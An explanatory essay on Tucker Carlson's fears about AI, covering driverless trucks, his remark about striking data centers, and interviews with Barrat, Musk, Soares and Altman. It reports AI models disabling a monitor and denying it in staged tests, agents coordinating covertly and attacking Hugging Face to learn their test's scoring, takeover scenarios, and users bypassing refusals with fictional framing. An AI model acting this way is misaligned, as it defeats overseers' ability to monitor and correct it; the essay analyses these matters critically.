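# Tucker Carlson's populist fears about artificial intelligence

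## Carlson's first warnings about machines, 2018 to 2023

Tucker Carlson is a right-wing American commentator. He worked for CNN and MSNBC before Fox News hired him in 2009, and from late 2016 he hosted *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, an evening program of interviews and long monologues. Finney's *Just like a FOX*, a profile for a trucking magazine, put the program's audience in November 2018 at 2.8 million, the third largest in cable news. The Federalist (2020) said it had just broken the record for the most-watched cable news show. Advertisers left the program in December 2018 after Carlson said on air that mass immigration made the country "poor and dirtier". Lachlan Murdoch, the chairman of the Fox empire, praised Carlson's counterattack, according to a former Fox employee cited in The New York Times' *How Tucker Carlson Stoked White Fear to Conquer Cable*.

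Fox fired Carlson in April 2023. He moved to the internet, founded his own network and now hosts *The Tucker Carlson Show*, a video podcast. It is hard to say how many people watch it. CJR's *'All I Have Is the Power to Talk and Be Heard'* (2026) mentioned 1.5 million YouTube views for a recent episode on biblical giants, but that figure covers one episode on one platform, and Carlson told the interviewer, "I have no real idea who watches our show."

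Carlson's populism sets ordinary people against an elite that he says rules at their expense. In Salon's *Tucker Carlson bashes capitalism, says he might vote for Elizabeth Warren* (2019), he said that he was no libertarian, that he would shut payday lenders "like tomorrow", and that what upset him most was a tax code that taxes wages more than capital. He argued that Republicans had spent a century representing investors and had not noticed that their voters were now wage earners. His first warnings about machines grew out of that complaint.

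### The driverless truck

In January 2017 Carlson was already pressing guests about what would happen to drivers once vehicles drove themselves. PJ Media's *Demonizing Driverless Cars* (2017) described two such segments, in which Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, mostly dodged the question and the engineering professor Hod Lipson admitted he had no good answer. Carlson made clear then that he favored technological progress, but his position soon hardened. In a speech to the firefighters' union, apparently the same year, he said that President Trump should ban automated trucks. "What are those people going to do next, write software?" he asked of the drivers, according to the North State Journal.

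The best-known version dates from November 2018, when the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro interviewed Carlson on his Sunday show about Carlson's book *Ship of Fools*. Shapiro asked whether he would restrict trucking companies' use of self-driving technology to "artificially maintain" the number of jobs. "Are you joking? In a second," Carlson replied. He said that as president he would tell the Department of Transportation that "we're not letting driverless trucks on the road, period". A listener's transcription from the time, in *Tucker Carlson Fails at Capitalism*, matches Savage's later one, in *AI propaganda strikes again*, almost word for word.

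Carlson gave his reasons in about half a minute and expanded on them to Finney that winter. He said driving is the most common job for high-school-educated men in all fifty states, and that those men's wages had already fallen by 11 percent in thirty years. If driving jobs disappear, the men have few alternatives, because farm work and manufacturing have shrunk in the same places. He told Finney that men who do not succeed at work "don't get married and families fall apart", and that whole communities outside the cities would collapse. He thought this harm outweighed any saving on freight, so the state would be justified in banning self-driving trucks even if they worked perfectly.

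That last step depends on Carlson's view of what markets are for. The Washington Examiner's *Sorry, Tucker Carlson, but big government cannot fix the modern-day Luddite's problem* (2019) quoted at length a January 2019 monologue in which he called market capitalism "a tool, like a staple gun or a toaster" and said that an economic system that destroys families was not worth having.

Trucking is certainly a huge employer of men without degrees. The North State Journal put the number of professional truck drivers at 3.5 million, which is close to the official count if delivery drivers are included. Savage, passing on a point from the technology writer Cory Doctorow, objects that this category includes many van drivers, whose jobs are harder to automate because somebody still has to carry the parcel to the door. The objection is fair, but Savage overstates it by calling the van drivers a majority.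 The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted somewhat under two million heavy-truck drivers in 2018 and around 1.4 million delivery drivers. Carlson also spoke to Shapiro of 10 million men losing their work, according to a paraphrase by WFLA (2023). That is nearly three times the number of truck drivers and more than the North State Journal's figure of roughly 8 million for the entire industry.

The fifty-state claim is much stronger than the national one, and Carlson named no source for it when he made it to Shapiro. His wording has also varied. He said "driving" to Shapiro but "trucking" to Finney, and on his own show on 1 June 2026 he narrowed the group to white men with a high-school education, adding "I think this is correct", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). It is safer to say that driving is among the largest occupations, and quite possibly the largest, for American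 men who stopped at high school.

Shapiro gave his fullest reply in writing in January 2019, responding to the monologue rather than the truck ban. In *Tucker Carlson Claims Market Capitalism Has Undermined American Society. He's Wrong*, he acknowledged the symptoms, including rising suicide and overdose rates and fewer new families. He put much of the blame on government, especially welfare programs that had made it easier to raise children outside marriage. He wrote that supply and demand had lifted most of humanity out of extreme poverty, and "If we've blown that advantage, that's our own fault." Boose (2019) quotes this passage in *Tucker Carlson is right* in order to attack it. Carlson and Shapiro agree that families are in trouble but disagree about the cause. If Shapiro is right, saving the trucking jobs would not address the main problem.

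Others applied the market argument to trucks directly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't Ban Technology of Tomorrow to Save Jobs of Yesterday* pointed to farming, which employed about 90 percent of Americans in 1790 and accounts for about 3 percent of the economy now. Displaced farmhands and their children found other work, much of it in trades that nobody in 1790 could have named. A ban would also forgo the savings expected from driverless trucks. The Daily Wire's *In Tucker Carlson's World, It's Not America First, It's Tucker First*, a 2026 attack from Shapiro's own outlet, cited projections that autonomous vehicles would cut logistics costs by 30 to 50 percent.

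The farm comparison is a weaker answer to Carlson than it looks, because that change took most of two centuries. The institute concedes that some displaced workers are too old to retrain or unable to move, and those are the people he was talking about. But Carlson weakened his own case by telling Shapiro that the social damage would be unsustainable whether the jobs vanished over five years, ten or thirty. Over thirty years, most of today's drivers will retire anyway. The question then is whether their sons can find other work, and the history of farming suggests they can.

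McGillis gives a better reply in *Autonomous Trucking and the Truckers* by accepting Carlson's premise that the welfare of working men and their families should decide the matter. He notes that long-haul drivers sit all day, sleep badly and spend weeks away from home. By some estimates their divorce rate is the second-highest of any occupation, and they are ten times as likely as the average worker to die at work. Preserving this job by law is an odd way to keep fathers in families. McGillis expected machines to take over highway driving first and leave people the awkward work at either end of the trip, such as navigating back alleys, dealing with customers and unloading.

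Driverless trucks have since arrived. McGillis wrote in 2023 that Aurora would start driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2024, but they did not begin until the spring of 2025. By that December Aurora had a working business, which its chief executive discussed in an interview for On with Kara Swisher's *Driverless Semi-Trucks Are Here & Coming to a Highway Near You* (2025). A second firm, Kodiak, operates in the Permian Basin oilfields of Texas. Federal policymakers have been discussing conditions rather than a ban. According to The Blaze, a proposed federal bill would require the remote operators who assist the trucks to hold commercial licenses and work from the United States.

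The social collapse that Carlson predicted has not happened, or at least machines have not caused it. In June 2026 he spent an hour on the troubles of American truckers. His guest, the former long-haul driver Gord Magill, blamed deregulation since 1980, low pay, and companies that hire exploited and badly trained drivers from abroad. Magill had not driven for two and a half years and said he had been displaced from his industry, by which he meant displaced by other drivers.

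### Barrat, Musk and the off switch

In 2022 Carlson took up the worry of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. His argument about trucks had not depended on machines disobeying anyone. He interviewed James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote the 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. The full interview ran on *Tucker Carlson Today*, his long-form program on the streaming service Fox Nation, and excerpts aired on the evening show the night before. The interview probably dates from the second half of May, because Carlson opened with a remark, "The game is over", that a scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had made in the middle of that month.

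Carlson got the story wrong. As quoted in The New American's *Will It Spell Man's Doom When AI Starts Creating AI?*, he told viewers that DeepMind claimed to have an AI that "exceeds the capacity of human beings". The scientist, Nando de Freitas, had been writing about Gato, a system that could handle several hundred different tasks, many of them less well than a skilled person. The "game" was the search for a route to human-level AI, and de Freitas thought the remaining work was chiefly to build bigger and better versions of what already existed. That was a bold forecast, but he did not claim that AI had already surpassed humans.

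Barrat argued more carefully, beginning with the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the short-term problem is who controls AI and the long-term problem is whether anyone can. He then explained the "intelligence explosion". People have taught machines one human skill after another, he argued, and designing AI is another such skill. Once machines do it better than people, each generation can build a more capable successor. The Washington Examiner's *Humans must create 'friendly' machines as artificial intelligence gets smarter, author says* quoted him as saying that "AI sets the pace of intelligence growth, not humans". In his account, this process ends in superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task.

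In a clip that WXXI's *Connections with Evan Dawson* later played, Barrat said that advanced machines would develop drives of their own, such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves. The reasoning is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and keeps running. He therefore told Carlson that we have to make the machines "friendly". Researchers call this alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend. The New American reported that Carlson closed by wondering how anyone could make machines friendly, "especially when they're smarter than you". He was right to ask, and no one has a full answer yet.

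A year later Carlson put a similar question to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and at the time also ran Twitter. He interviewed Musk on 13 April 2023, and Fox aired the interview in two parts on 17 and 18 April. Carlson asked whether AI could really seize power and "reach a point where you couldn't turn it off", so that it made people's decisions for them. "Yeah, absolutely," Musk answered, in the clip transcribed by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Video News Clips*. Carlson had asked only whether this was conceivable, but Musk added, "That's definitely where things are headed for sure," according to NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks 'Digital God'*.

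Musk was more guarded about outright catastrophe. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quotes him as saying that AI "has the potential of civilizational destruction". He said the probability, however small one might think it, was not trivial, but he gave no number. Asked for specifics, he said a superintelligent system that writes extremely well and keeps learning what convinces people could enter social media and shift public opinion. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* quotes him as asking, "how would we even know?" *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) reports that he also expected AI to have a significant influence on elections.

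Musk called for early regulation of AI. Aircraft and cars are dangerous when they are badly built or maintained, and the state oversees both. Musk argued that if regulators wait for a disaster before making rules for AI, they may be too late, because "The AI may be in control at that point." He said he had used his only private meeting with President Obama to urge such rules.

Musk also told Carlson how he had come to help found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He said he used to stay with Google co-founder Larry Page and argue about AI safety late into the night. According to Musk, Page wanted "a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible" and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* retold the story. Viewers heard only Musk's side, and The Daily Upside quoted him hedging it as "my perception". Musk said OpenAI was now training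 its AI "to lie", so he would build a rival, "TruthGPT", that would seek the truth about the universe. He reasoned that it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe.

Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk warns AI could cause 'civilization destruction'* (2023) noted the awkwardness of such warnings from a man so deeply involved in AI, and Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) pointed out that the announcement came just weeks after he had called for a halt in AI development. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. His new company, xAI, was already registered when he met Carlson, and it released a competing chatbot that November. A pause by the leading companies would have helped xAI catch up. Musk's fear of AI was years older than xAI, so this commercial interest doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a good reason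 to discount what he said about OpenAI and Google in particular. He was also a strange ally for Carlson because Tesla had spent years trying to make vehicles drive themselves.

Carlson left Fox within a week of the broadcast. By then he feared losing control of AI as well as losing jobs to driverless trucks. He had made the case against the trucks himself, putting it in a book, citing a statistic, though a shaky one, and naming a remedy. On loss of control he mostly asked questions, and Barrat and Musk explained the mechanism, described the scale of the danger and called for rules. The newer fear is also harder to fit into his populism, because an AI that nobody can switch off endangers its owner too, whereas a driverless truck enriches its owner at the driver's expense. By 2024 his fear of losing control had led to a remark about attacking data centers, the buildings full of computers that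 train and run AI models. By 2026 his concern about trucks had grown into a broader argument about work and purpose.

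## Machine takeover and the remark about striking data centers

In April 2024, a year after he left Fox, Carlson appeared on episode 2138 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, one of the most popular podcasts in the world. He went much further on AI than he had with Barrat or Musk, saying that maybe "a good use of nuclear weapons would be to hit the data centers". When Rogan laughed, Carlson said, "No, I'm serious," and asked, "Why is that crazy?", as quoted in Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson Completely Dismisses Darwin’s Theory of Evolution*.

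According to All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns*, Rogan believes that biological intelligence is "essentially a caterpillar" that spins a cocoon without knowing why, and that a new, digital form of life will emerge from it. Rogan thought this would happen soon, and that AI would at some point become a god. Carlson replied that a machine cleverer than any person would still be "something that people created" and therefore not a god, though he expected people to worship it.

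That prediction was plausible, since Anthony Levandowski, who later co-founded the self-driving truck company Otto, had set up a church devoted to AI in 2015. All Israel News cites the Google engineer Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that "we need a new religion" and that a universe full of machine intelligence was about as close to God as he could imagine. It also counts OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among those who share Rogan's view. But it quotes Sutskever as wanting an AI that loves people as parents love their children, which is nearly the opposite of a cocoon that people leave behind.

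Carlson built his argument on Rogan's forecast. If AI was "bad for people", he said, "we should strangle it in its crib". If it was going to become what Rogan had described, people had "a moral obligation to murder it immediately", and since it was not alive, they need not feel bad. He asked why nobody just blew up the data centers. Because the argument is conditional, part of it is a fair challenge to people like Rogan: anyone who truly expects machines to enslave or exterminate humanity ought to be trying to stop them. But Carlson shared the forecast, arguing that AI would likely escape human control and that "we will be controlled by the thing that we made".

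"Bad for people" covers far more than extinction, though. Carlson thought driverless trucks were bad for people too, but he only wanted to keep them off the road. A duty to destroy AI follows, if at all, from the much stronger claim that it will kill or enslave everybody. Carlson also jumped from stopping the technology to bombing it, although a government can close a data center on its own territory by cutting the power.

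Rogan granted that striking the data centers was not crazy "if you think that human beings are the end of this evolutionary chain", but he doubts that they are. *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI* (Biles, 2024) summarizes his view as the belief that only humans think humans are important. Carlson answered by rejecting evolution. He said that God had created people "distinctly, and animals", and that there was no evidence that people descended from single-celled life.

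So the two men were arguing about whether humans have a special worth, which Carlson believes comes from God. If he is right, a more intelligent successor would not be an improvement, because people's worth doesn't depend on their intelligence. If humans are instead one stage in a longer process, their replacement is sad for them but not obviously wrong. Carlson had encountered this argument before, when Musk told him that Larry Page had called Musk a "speciesist".

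Carlson is wrong about the fossils. Rocks preserve single-celled life from more than three billion years ago and a long series of later transitional animals. But his case against AI does not depend on his claim about fossils. A person can accept evolution and still think human extinction would be a catastrophe, because one species replacing another does not show that it should have. Musk also fears AI, but Mediaite reported that he agreed with a post calling Carlson a "zealot" over these remarks.

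Carlson also said the country was allowing "greedy, stupid, childless" software engineers in northern California to "flirt with the extinction of mankind". He fits loss of control into his populism by presenting it as a gamble that a small group is taking on everyone else's behalf.

### Airstrikes with and without a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about attacking data centers a year earlier. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an essay for Time magazine, he called for a worldwide ban on training large AI models, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on computing power and a system for tracking the specialized chips. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster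 of chips, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky wrote that the countries enforcing the ban should accept some risk of nuclear war, though he did not propose using nuclear weapons. That risk makes his proposal alarming, as does the possibility that the country they bombed had never signed any agreement. But he treats strikes as a last resort, used to enforce a public rule that also binds the attackers, after the target has had the chance to comply. Carlson never said whose data centers he meant or who would give the order.

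The practical objections to Carlson's version are overwhelming. The world's largest concentration of data centers is in the suburbs of Northern Virginia, about thirty miles from the White House. A nuclear weapon there would kill a great many people unconnected to AI and wreck computers that banks and hospitals rely on. There is also a moral objection, which Carlson himself had supplied in the same conversation. By Biles's account, he compared AI with the atomic bomb, reasoning that if it is immoral to unleash a godlike power on civilians, letting AI escape may be unwise too. His premise applies at least as strongly to nuclear strikes.

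A president also has no legal authority to bomb American companies that are operating lawfully. Abroad, the United Nations Charter permits force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is not an attack. The most likely foreign target would be China, which has nuclear weapons and might use them in response.

The effect of striking data centers might not last, either. A trained model is a file, so copies of it can survive elsewhere, as can the people who know how to train the next one. Only a handful of factories make advanced chips, so destroying enough chips could set the industry back by years. But without an agreement to stop, somebody would use those years to rebuild. Carlson does not appear to have withdrawn the remark or turned it into a policy.

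### Lying, consciousness and control

By May 2025 Carlson was saying that humans had already lost control of AI. On the 20 May episode of his show he interviewed Shawn Ryan, a former Navy SEAL and podcast host. They came to AI after Ryan said that everything was a lie and gave Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, as an example. "AI is already at this point beyond human control," Carlson said, as quoted by Sportskeeda. He said it was "lying to the people who created it, which suggests consciousness". He presented this as his understanding of a concern he had heard from unnamed "people who are involved". Ryan disagreed about consciousness.

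The part about lying had some basis. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, had reported on staged tests of OpenAI's o1 model in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). The model sometimes switched off a mechanism meant to monitor it, and usually denied it when the testers asked.

A chatbot's false statements do not show that it is conscious. Many of them are not lies. The system produces words that are likely to come next, given its training, and a confident wrong date can be more likely than an admission of ignorance. Even real deception does not require consciousness. Poker programs bluff because bluffing wins money on average, and they calculate how often to do it.

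Carlson said in 2026 that animals cannot deceive, which would make a lying machine look eerily human. But many animals do deceive. The killdeer, an American bird, leads foxes away from its nest by dragging a wing as if it were broken. The drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls and steals the food that other animals drop as they flee. Some orchids, which have no brain, get male bees to pollinate them by imitating the look and scent of a female bee.

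None of this proves that AI systems lack consciousness, and nobody has a reliable test for it. According to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Carlson asked Sam Altman that September whether ChatGPT was alive. Altman said no, but he runs the company that sells it.

If Carlson were right about consciousness, it would weaken his earlier argument to Rogan that people could murder AI with a clear conscience because it was not alive. A conscious machine might be able to suffer, so destroying it would at least need a justification. He could answer that God gave special worth to humans alone, but then the machine's consciousness would hardly matter to his argument.

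Consciousness hardly matters to the question of control, since a machine might obey or disobey people whether or not it is conscious. In May 2025 people could still correct AI systems and switch them off. Three weeks before the Ryan episode, for example, OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much.

An incident in July 2026 came closer to what Carlson had described. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked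 mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

Hundreds of agents did something serious that nobody had asked for, and the barriers meant to contain them failed. People lost control of those agents for a time, but this was well short of what Carlson announced in 2025, because people discovered and studied the attack, and OpenAI could still retrain its models or shut them down. The attack is also easy to explain without assuming the agents were conscious, because training rewards a system for scoring well and these agents tried to find out how the scoring worked.

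### Nate Soares's case for a halt

Carlson returned to the subject of machine takeover on 11 September 2026, when he released an interview with Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported on the interview in Spanish.

Soares first explained that company leaders want superintelligence because they hope to squeeze a thousand years of technological progress into two, curing cancer and then aging, according to RT en Español's *Experto explica a Tucker Carlson por qué hay tanto empeño en crear* (2026). Companies use the money from today's models to build bigger data centers, which make the next models possible. Once machines are much more intelligent than people, the intelligence explosion that Barrat had described to Carlson in 2022 can begin. Soares added that the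 machines could work out how to run robot factories and build better robots.

The next step in the argument is that such machines would pursue aims that were not exactly what people wanted or asked for, because of how companies make them. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behavior scores well, rather than writing goals into it. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an earlier interview with Soares, describes such systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". A model can score well while pursuing something that only overlaps with the intended goal, and the difference may not show until the model can do more. People who make this argument often compare training with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced humans who invented contraception, though this comparison is unlikely to persuade Carlson.

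Soares argues that this could lead to catastrophe without any malice. He had made the same case in English the previous December, saying in The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025) that "most objectives can be better achieved with a transformed world" and that people could not survive most of the transformations. RT en Español's *Cómo la superinteligencia podría destruir el planeta* (2026) reports the scenario he gave Carlson. Automated factories would produce robots and data centers until together they could reproduce without human help. They would then consume the planet's resources and ignore human instructions.

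Soares thought the machines might prefer a hotter Earth, because computers produce heat and a hotter planet sheds it faster. He thought the temperature could reach hundreds of degrees, as long as the computers did not melt. Hotter bodies do radiate more heat, sixteen times as much if their absolute temperature doubles, but the rest is conjecture. Soares called the destruction of the planet the most likely result of building superintelligence. A year earlier, he had told a British newspaper that the chance of human extinction was at least 95 percent if AI development stayed on its current path.

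Soares does not claim to know how the machines would win. He compared the contest to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which anyone can predict the winner but not the moves. This is a good answer to critics who demand a detailed scenario, but chess players start with equal pieces. If a strong club player starts with an extra queen, Carlsen may well lose. At present people own the factories, the power stations and the weapons. That advantage shrinks as they hand the work over to machines, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast they do it and whether they notice trouble in time. The Hugging Face attack suggests that some warnings will come early, but a figure of 95 percent leaves very little room for people to act on them.

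On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, Soares argued that, as a remedy, the United States, China and other countries should stop the technology together. In another interview, he and the podcaster Jim Rutt compared a treaty to do this with a ban on enriching uranium, though Rutt tentatively thought the proposal was a mistake. The comparison partly holds because enrichment takes large plants and training a leading model takes a huge stock of special chips and a lot of power, so inspectors would have something to look for in either case. But every large economy wants AI, whereas few countries have ever wanted to enrich uranium. A treaty would also need a way to deal with countries that cheat, for which Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes.

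Carlson told Soares that AI companies are more powerful than the government, according to RT en Español's *¿Cuán poderosa es la oligarquía tecnológica de la IA?* (2026). Soares agreed "in a sense". He said the companies gain that power when people do not understand what they are doing, and that their models can increasingly hack almost anything. He estimated that in January only Israel's Mossad and the American National Security Agency could break into a device without its owner clicking on or downloading something, and that by March Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could do it too. Soares admitted that he had no security clearance and did not know the exact figures.

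Even if his estimate is right, breaking into computers is very different from governing a country. A state can still tax an AI company, take it to court or cut off its electricity. In his remark to Rogan, Carlson assumed that a government could destroy the companies' data centers whenever it chose.

His view of power also fits badly with the worldwide halt Soares proposes, which would need governments strong enough to inspect every large data center and close any that break the rules. Carlson distrusts governments almost as much as companies. StationLM's *The Tucker Carlson Show* quotes him as saying in May 2026, in a discussion of surveillance, that the first step with such technology should be to "prevent anyone with institutional power from having it". He has also said he suspects that talk of a machine takeover hides a nearer danger.

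Jerry Kaplan rejects the takeover story. He earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, founded several Silicon Valley companies and now teaches at Stanford. Lehmann interviewed him for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), four weeks after Carlson's episode with Soares. Kaplan called the public debate a "clown show" and said the idea that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity was "complete and absolute nonsense". He would rather people worried about nearer problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

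Kaplan's scorn fits Carlson's claim to Ryan that the machine's lies were a sign it had woken up. It doesn't answer Soares, who argues that machines are dangerous if they are very capable and pursue the wrong goal, even if they never come alive or resent anybody. To answer him, a sceptic would have to show that developers can get the goals right, or that they will catch the wrong ones while they can still correct them. Kaplan comes closer to that question when he distinguishes chatbots from agents. He told Lehmann that a chatbot is like a dog that can bark but can't bite. He regards agents as more dangerous, and the attack on Hugging Face three months earlier supports his view.

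## The September 2025 interview with Sam Altman

On 10 September 2025 Carlson released an almost hour-long interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Barrat and Musk had warned Carlson about AI systems that other people were building, whereas Altman was building one himself. Carlson spent most of the interview asking him about right and wrong.

Carlson began by asking whether ChatGPT was alive. Altman said that it was not and didn't seem alive to him either, because such systems "don't do anything unless you ask", according to The Singju Post's transcript. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2025, but it has looked outdated since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. When Carlson asked about lying, Altman said that early versions would have guessed a year if asked when President Tucker Carlson was born. Carlson thought even this sounded like "an act of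 will". Altman felt nothing divine in the machine, though he admitted that using it feels like more than using "a really fancy calculator".

Carlson then said that the technology was on course to have more power than any living person. Altman replied that he used to worry about a few people or companies gaining that power, but now expected billions of users to become more capable together. His answer did not address who controls the AI those users rely on. Later in the interview, he said he lost the most sleep over very small decisions about how the model behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it every day. A company whose small decisions affect that many people has concentrated power, even if they all benefit.

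### Who chose ChatGPT's morals

Carlson asked what moral framework people had put into the machine, if it is only the product of its inputs. Altman said OpenAI first trains a model on an enormous range of human writing, good and bad, then aligns it by training it to answer some questions and refuse others. He said OpenAI sets out the intended behavior in a public document, the Model Spec. Carlson objected that the world's books contradict each other. He said the Marquis de Sade, who wrote novels celebrating sexual cruelty, has nothing in common with the Gospel of John, and asked what standard OpenAI had used to prefer one to the other.

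Altman said the company had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" and other people who think about the ethics of technology, and that "at the end we had to make some decisions". Carlson asked who had made them. Altman would not name his staff, but said he was the person to hold accountable, since he or the board could overrule any of those decisions.

Altman said that OpenAI had consulted philosophers, but he never gave the standard for choosing one answer over another. OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the philosophers, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) does not mention them. It describes dozens of employees writing the text, with input from colleagues in research, product, legal, communications and other departments. Altman was more forthright in accepting responsibility. But users cannot vote him out, and when the board dismissed him in November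 2023, he was back within five days.

Carlson next asked Altman where his own morality came from, and Altman named his family, community, school and religion. Carlson replied that the assumptions of one man's upbringing would then spread to billions of people. His objection rested on his claim that every moral code refers to a higher power, which is wrong. Aristotle based his ethics on what makes a human life go well, and Jeremy Bentham based his on pleasure and pain. An appeal to God would not settle much for a chatbot either, because believers disagree about many of the things people ask it. Carlson's question about the standard is still a good one, and it does not depend on belief in God.

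In his fullest answer, Altman said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view", including things he personally disagreed with. Carlson asked whether he would then be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Carlson's premise holds in the large African countries that the Pew Research Center has polled. Surveys it published in 2023 found that support for same-sex marriage was 2 percent in Nigeria, 9 percent in Kenya and 38 percent in South Africa. Nearly a fifth of humanity lives in Africa, so a true average would be much more conservative than the typical view in San Francisco.

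Altman replied that users should be free to disapprove of gay people and that the AI should not call those users "wrong or immoral or dumb". Letting each user keep his own view is a liberal principle of tolerance, and it has little to do with averaging people's views. In some countries most people want the law to punish homosexuality, and an honest average would have to include that wish. Tolerance is a better principle than the average, but OpenAI chose it, and Altman would have done better to say so and defend it.

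### The missing catechism

Near the end, Carlson argued that AI is a religion because people assume it is more powerful than they are and look to it for guidance. He said he takes hard decisions to his closest friends, his wife and God, but that AI gives a more certain answer than any person can. He added that a religion has a catechism that openly states what it is for and against. In his view AI also "does stand for something", and unless its makers admit what that is, it guides people "in a kind of stealthy way" toward conclusions they may not notice they are reaching.

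Carlson's definition of religion is far too wide. Courts and central banks are more powerful than any individual and people look to them for guidance, but nobody prays to them. Some users may worship AI, as Carlson had predicted to Rogan, but most want help with everyday tasks such as writing emails. Religions also aren't always open about their beliefs. The Druze of the Middle East keep their scriptures from outsiders and from many of their own members. Carlson's best point in the interview was his worry about hidden guidance, which doesn't depend on AI being a religion. It would apply equally to a newspaper that concealed its owner.

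Carlson asked whether there was any place to look up OpenAI's preferences, and Altman answered that the Model Spec was the text he was asking for. Altman said that before it existed, people could not tell whether a strange answer was a fault or what OpenAI intended. Carlson gave no sign of having read it. OpenAI first released the document in May 2024 and had updated it twice by April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents.

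Carlson could have learned a lot from the version of OpenAI's Model Spec in force that day (OpenAI, 2025). It ranks instructions, so that OpenAI's fixed rules override those of developers who build on the model, and developers' instructions override users'. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But if asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should clearly answer that these are wrong.

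The published text is only a partial catechism, because it explains whose instructions the model follows and when it should not give an opinion, but not why slavery is beyond debate while euthanasia is open to it. OpenAI also warned that the public version "may not include every detail", although it said the text was fully consistent with its intentions. It instructed the model to keep the company's non-public policies secret, and to neither confirm nor deny their contents if a user probed for them. Altman could therefore fairly say that OpenAI had published its rules, but users could not check whether the published rules were complete.

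The latest version of the Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, comes closer to what Carlson wanted. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* now groups the rules under five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. Few people oppose any of these values, but they disagree when two of them conflict. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text weak on such conflicts. He considers it philosophically similar to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", which are little help in hard cases. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully live up to the document. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models,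 published in January 2026, goes further in giving reasons for its rules and in ranking safety above ethics when the two conflict.

OpenAI has a reason for saying so little about ultimate values. It wrote in March 2026 that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own idea of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This fear is sensible, but OpenAI already does some adjudicating whenever it fixes a rule that no user can override. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the company's description of the arrangement, in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them.

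Altman also told Carlson that OpenAI had "a debate process with the world", which is real but small. In June 2023, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked their priorities for making AI safe, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. OpenAI published the largest exercise on the Spec itself, *Collective alignment* (2025), two weeks before the interview. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of an AI model applying the Spec.

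The 80 percent figure is weaker support than it sounds. The participants never read the Spec, all had to read English, and answered questions that OpenAI picked. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories, the subjects on which Carlson would most expect a Californian company to impose its views. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to adopt, and they were less likely to change higher-ranked rules. OpenAI itself wrote that on some questions cultural divides mean "no single default will satisfy everyone", which is roughly what Carlson had been telling Altman about Africa.

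### Suicide and assisted dying

Carlson brought up a lawsuit over a suicide that ChatGPT "appeared to facilitate". Fortune reported that the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, had sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. Altman called the death a tragedy. He said that ChatGPT repeatedly urged suicidal users to call a hotline, but that OpenAI did not alert the authorities. He thought it would be reasonable to alert them when a young person talked seriously about suicide and the company could not reach the parents. He conceded that people could get around a refusal by claiming to be writing a story or doing medical research, and said OpenAI should probably stop minors and adults in a fragile state from doing this.

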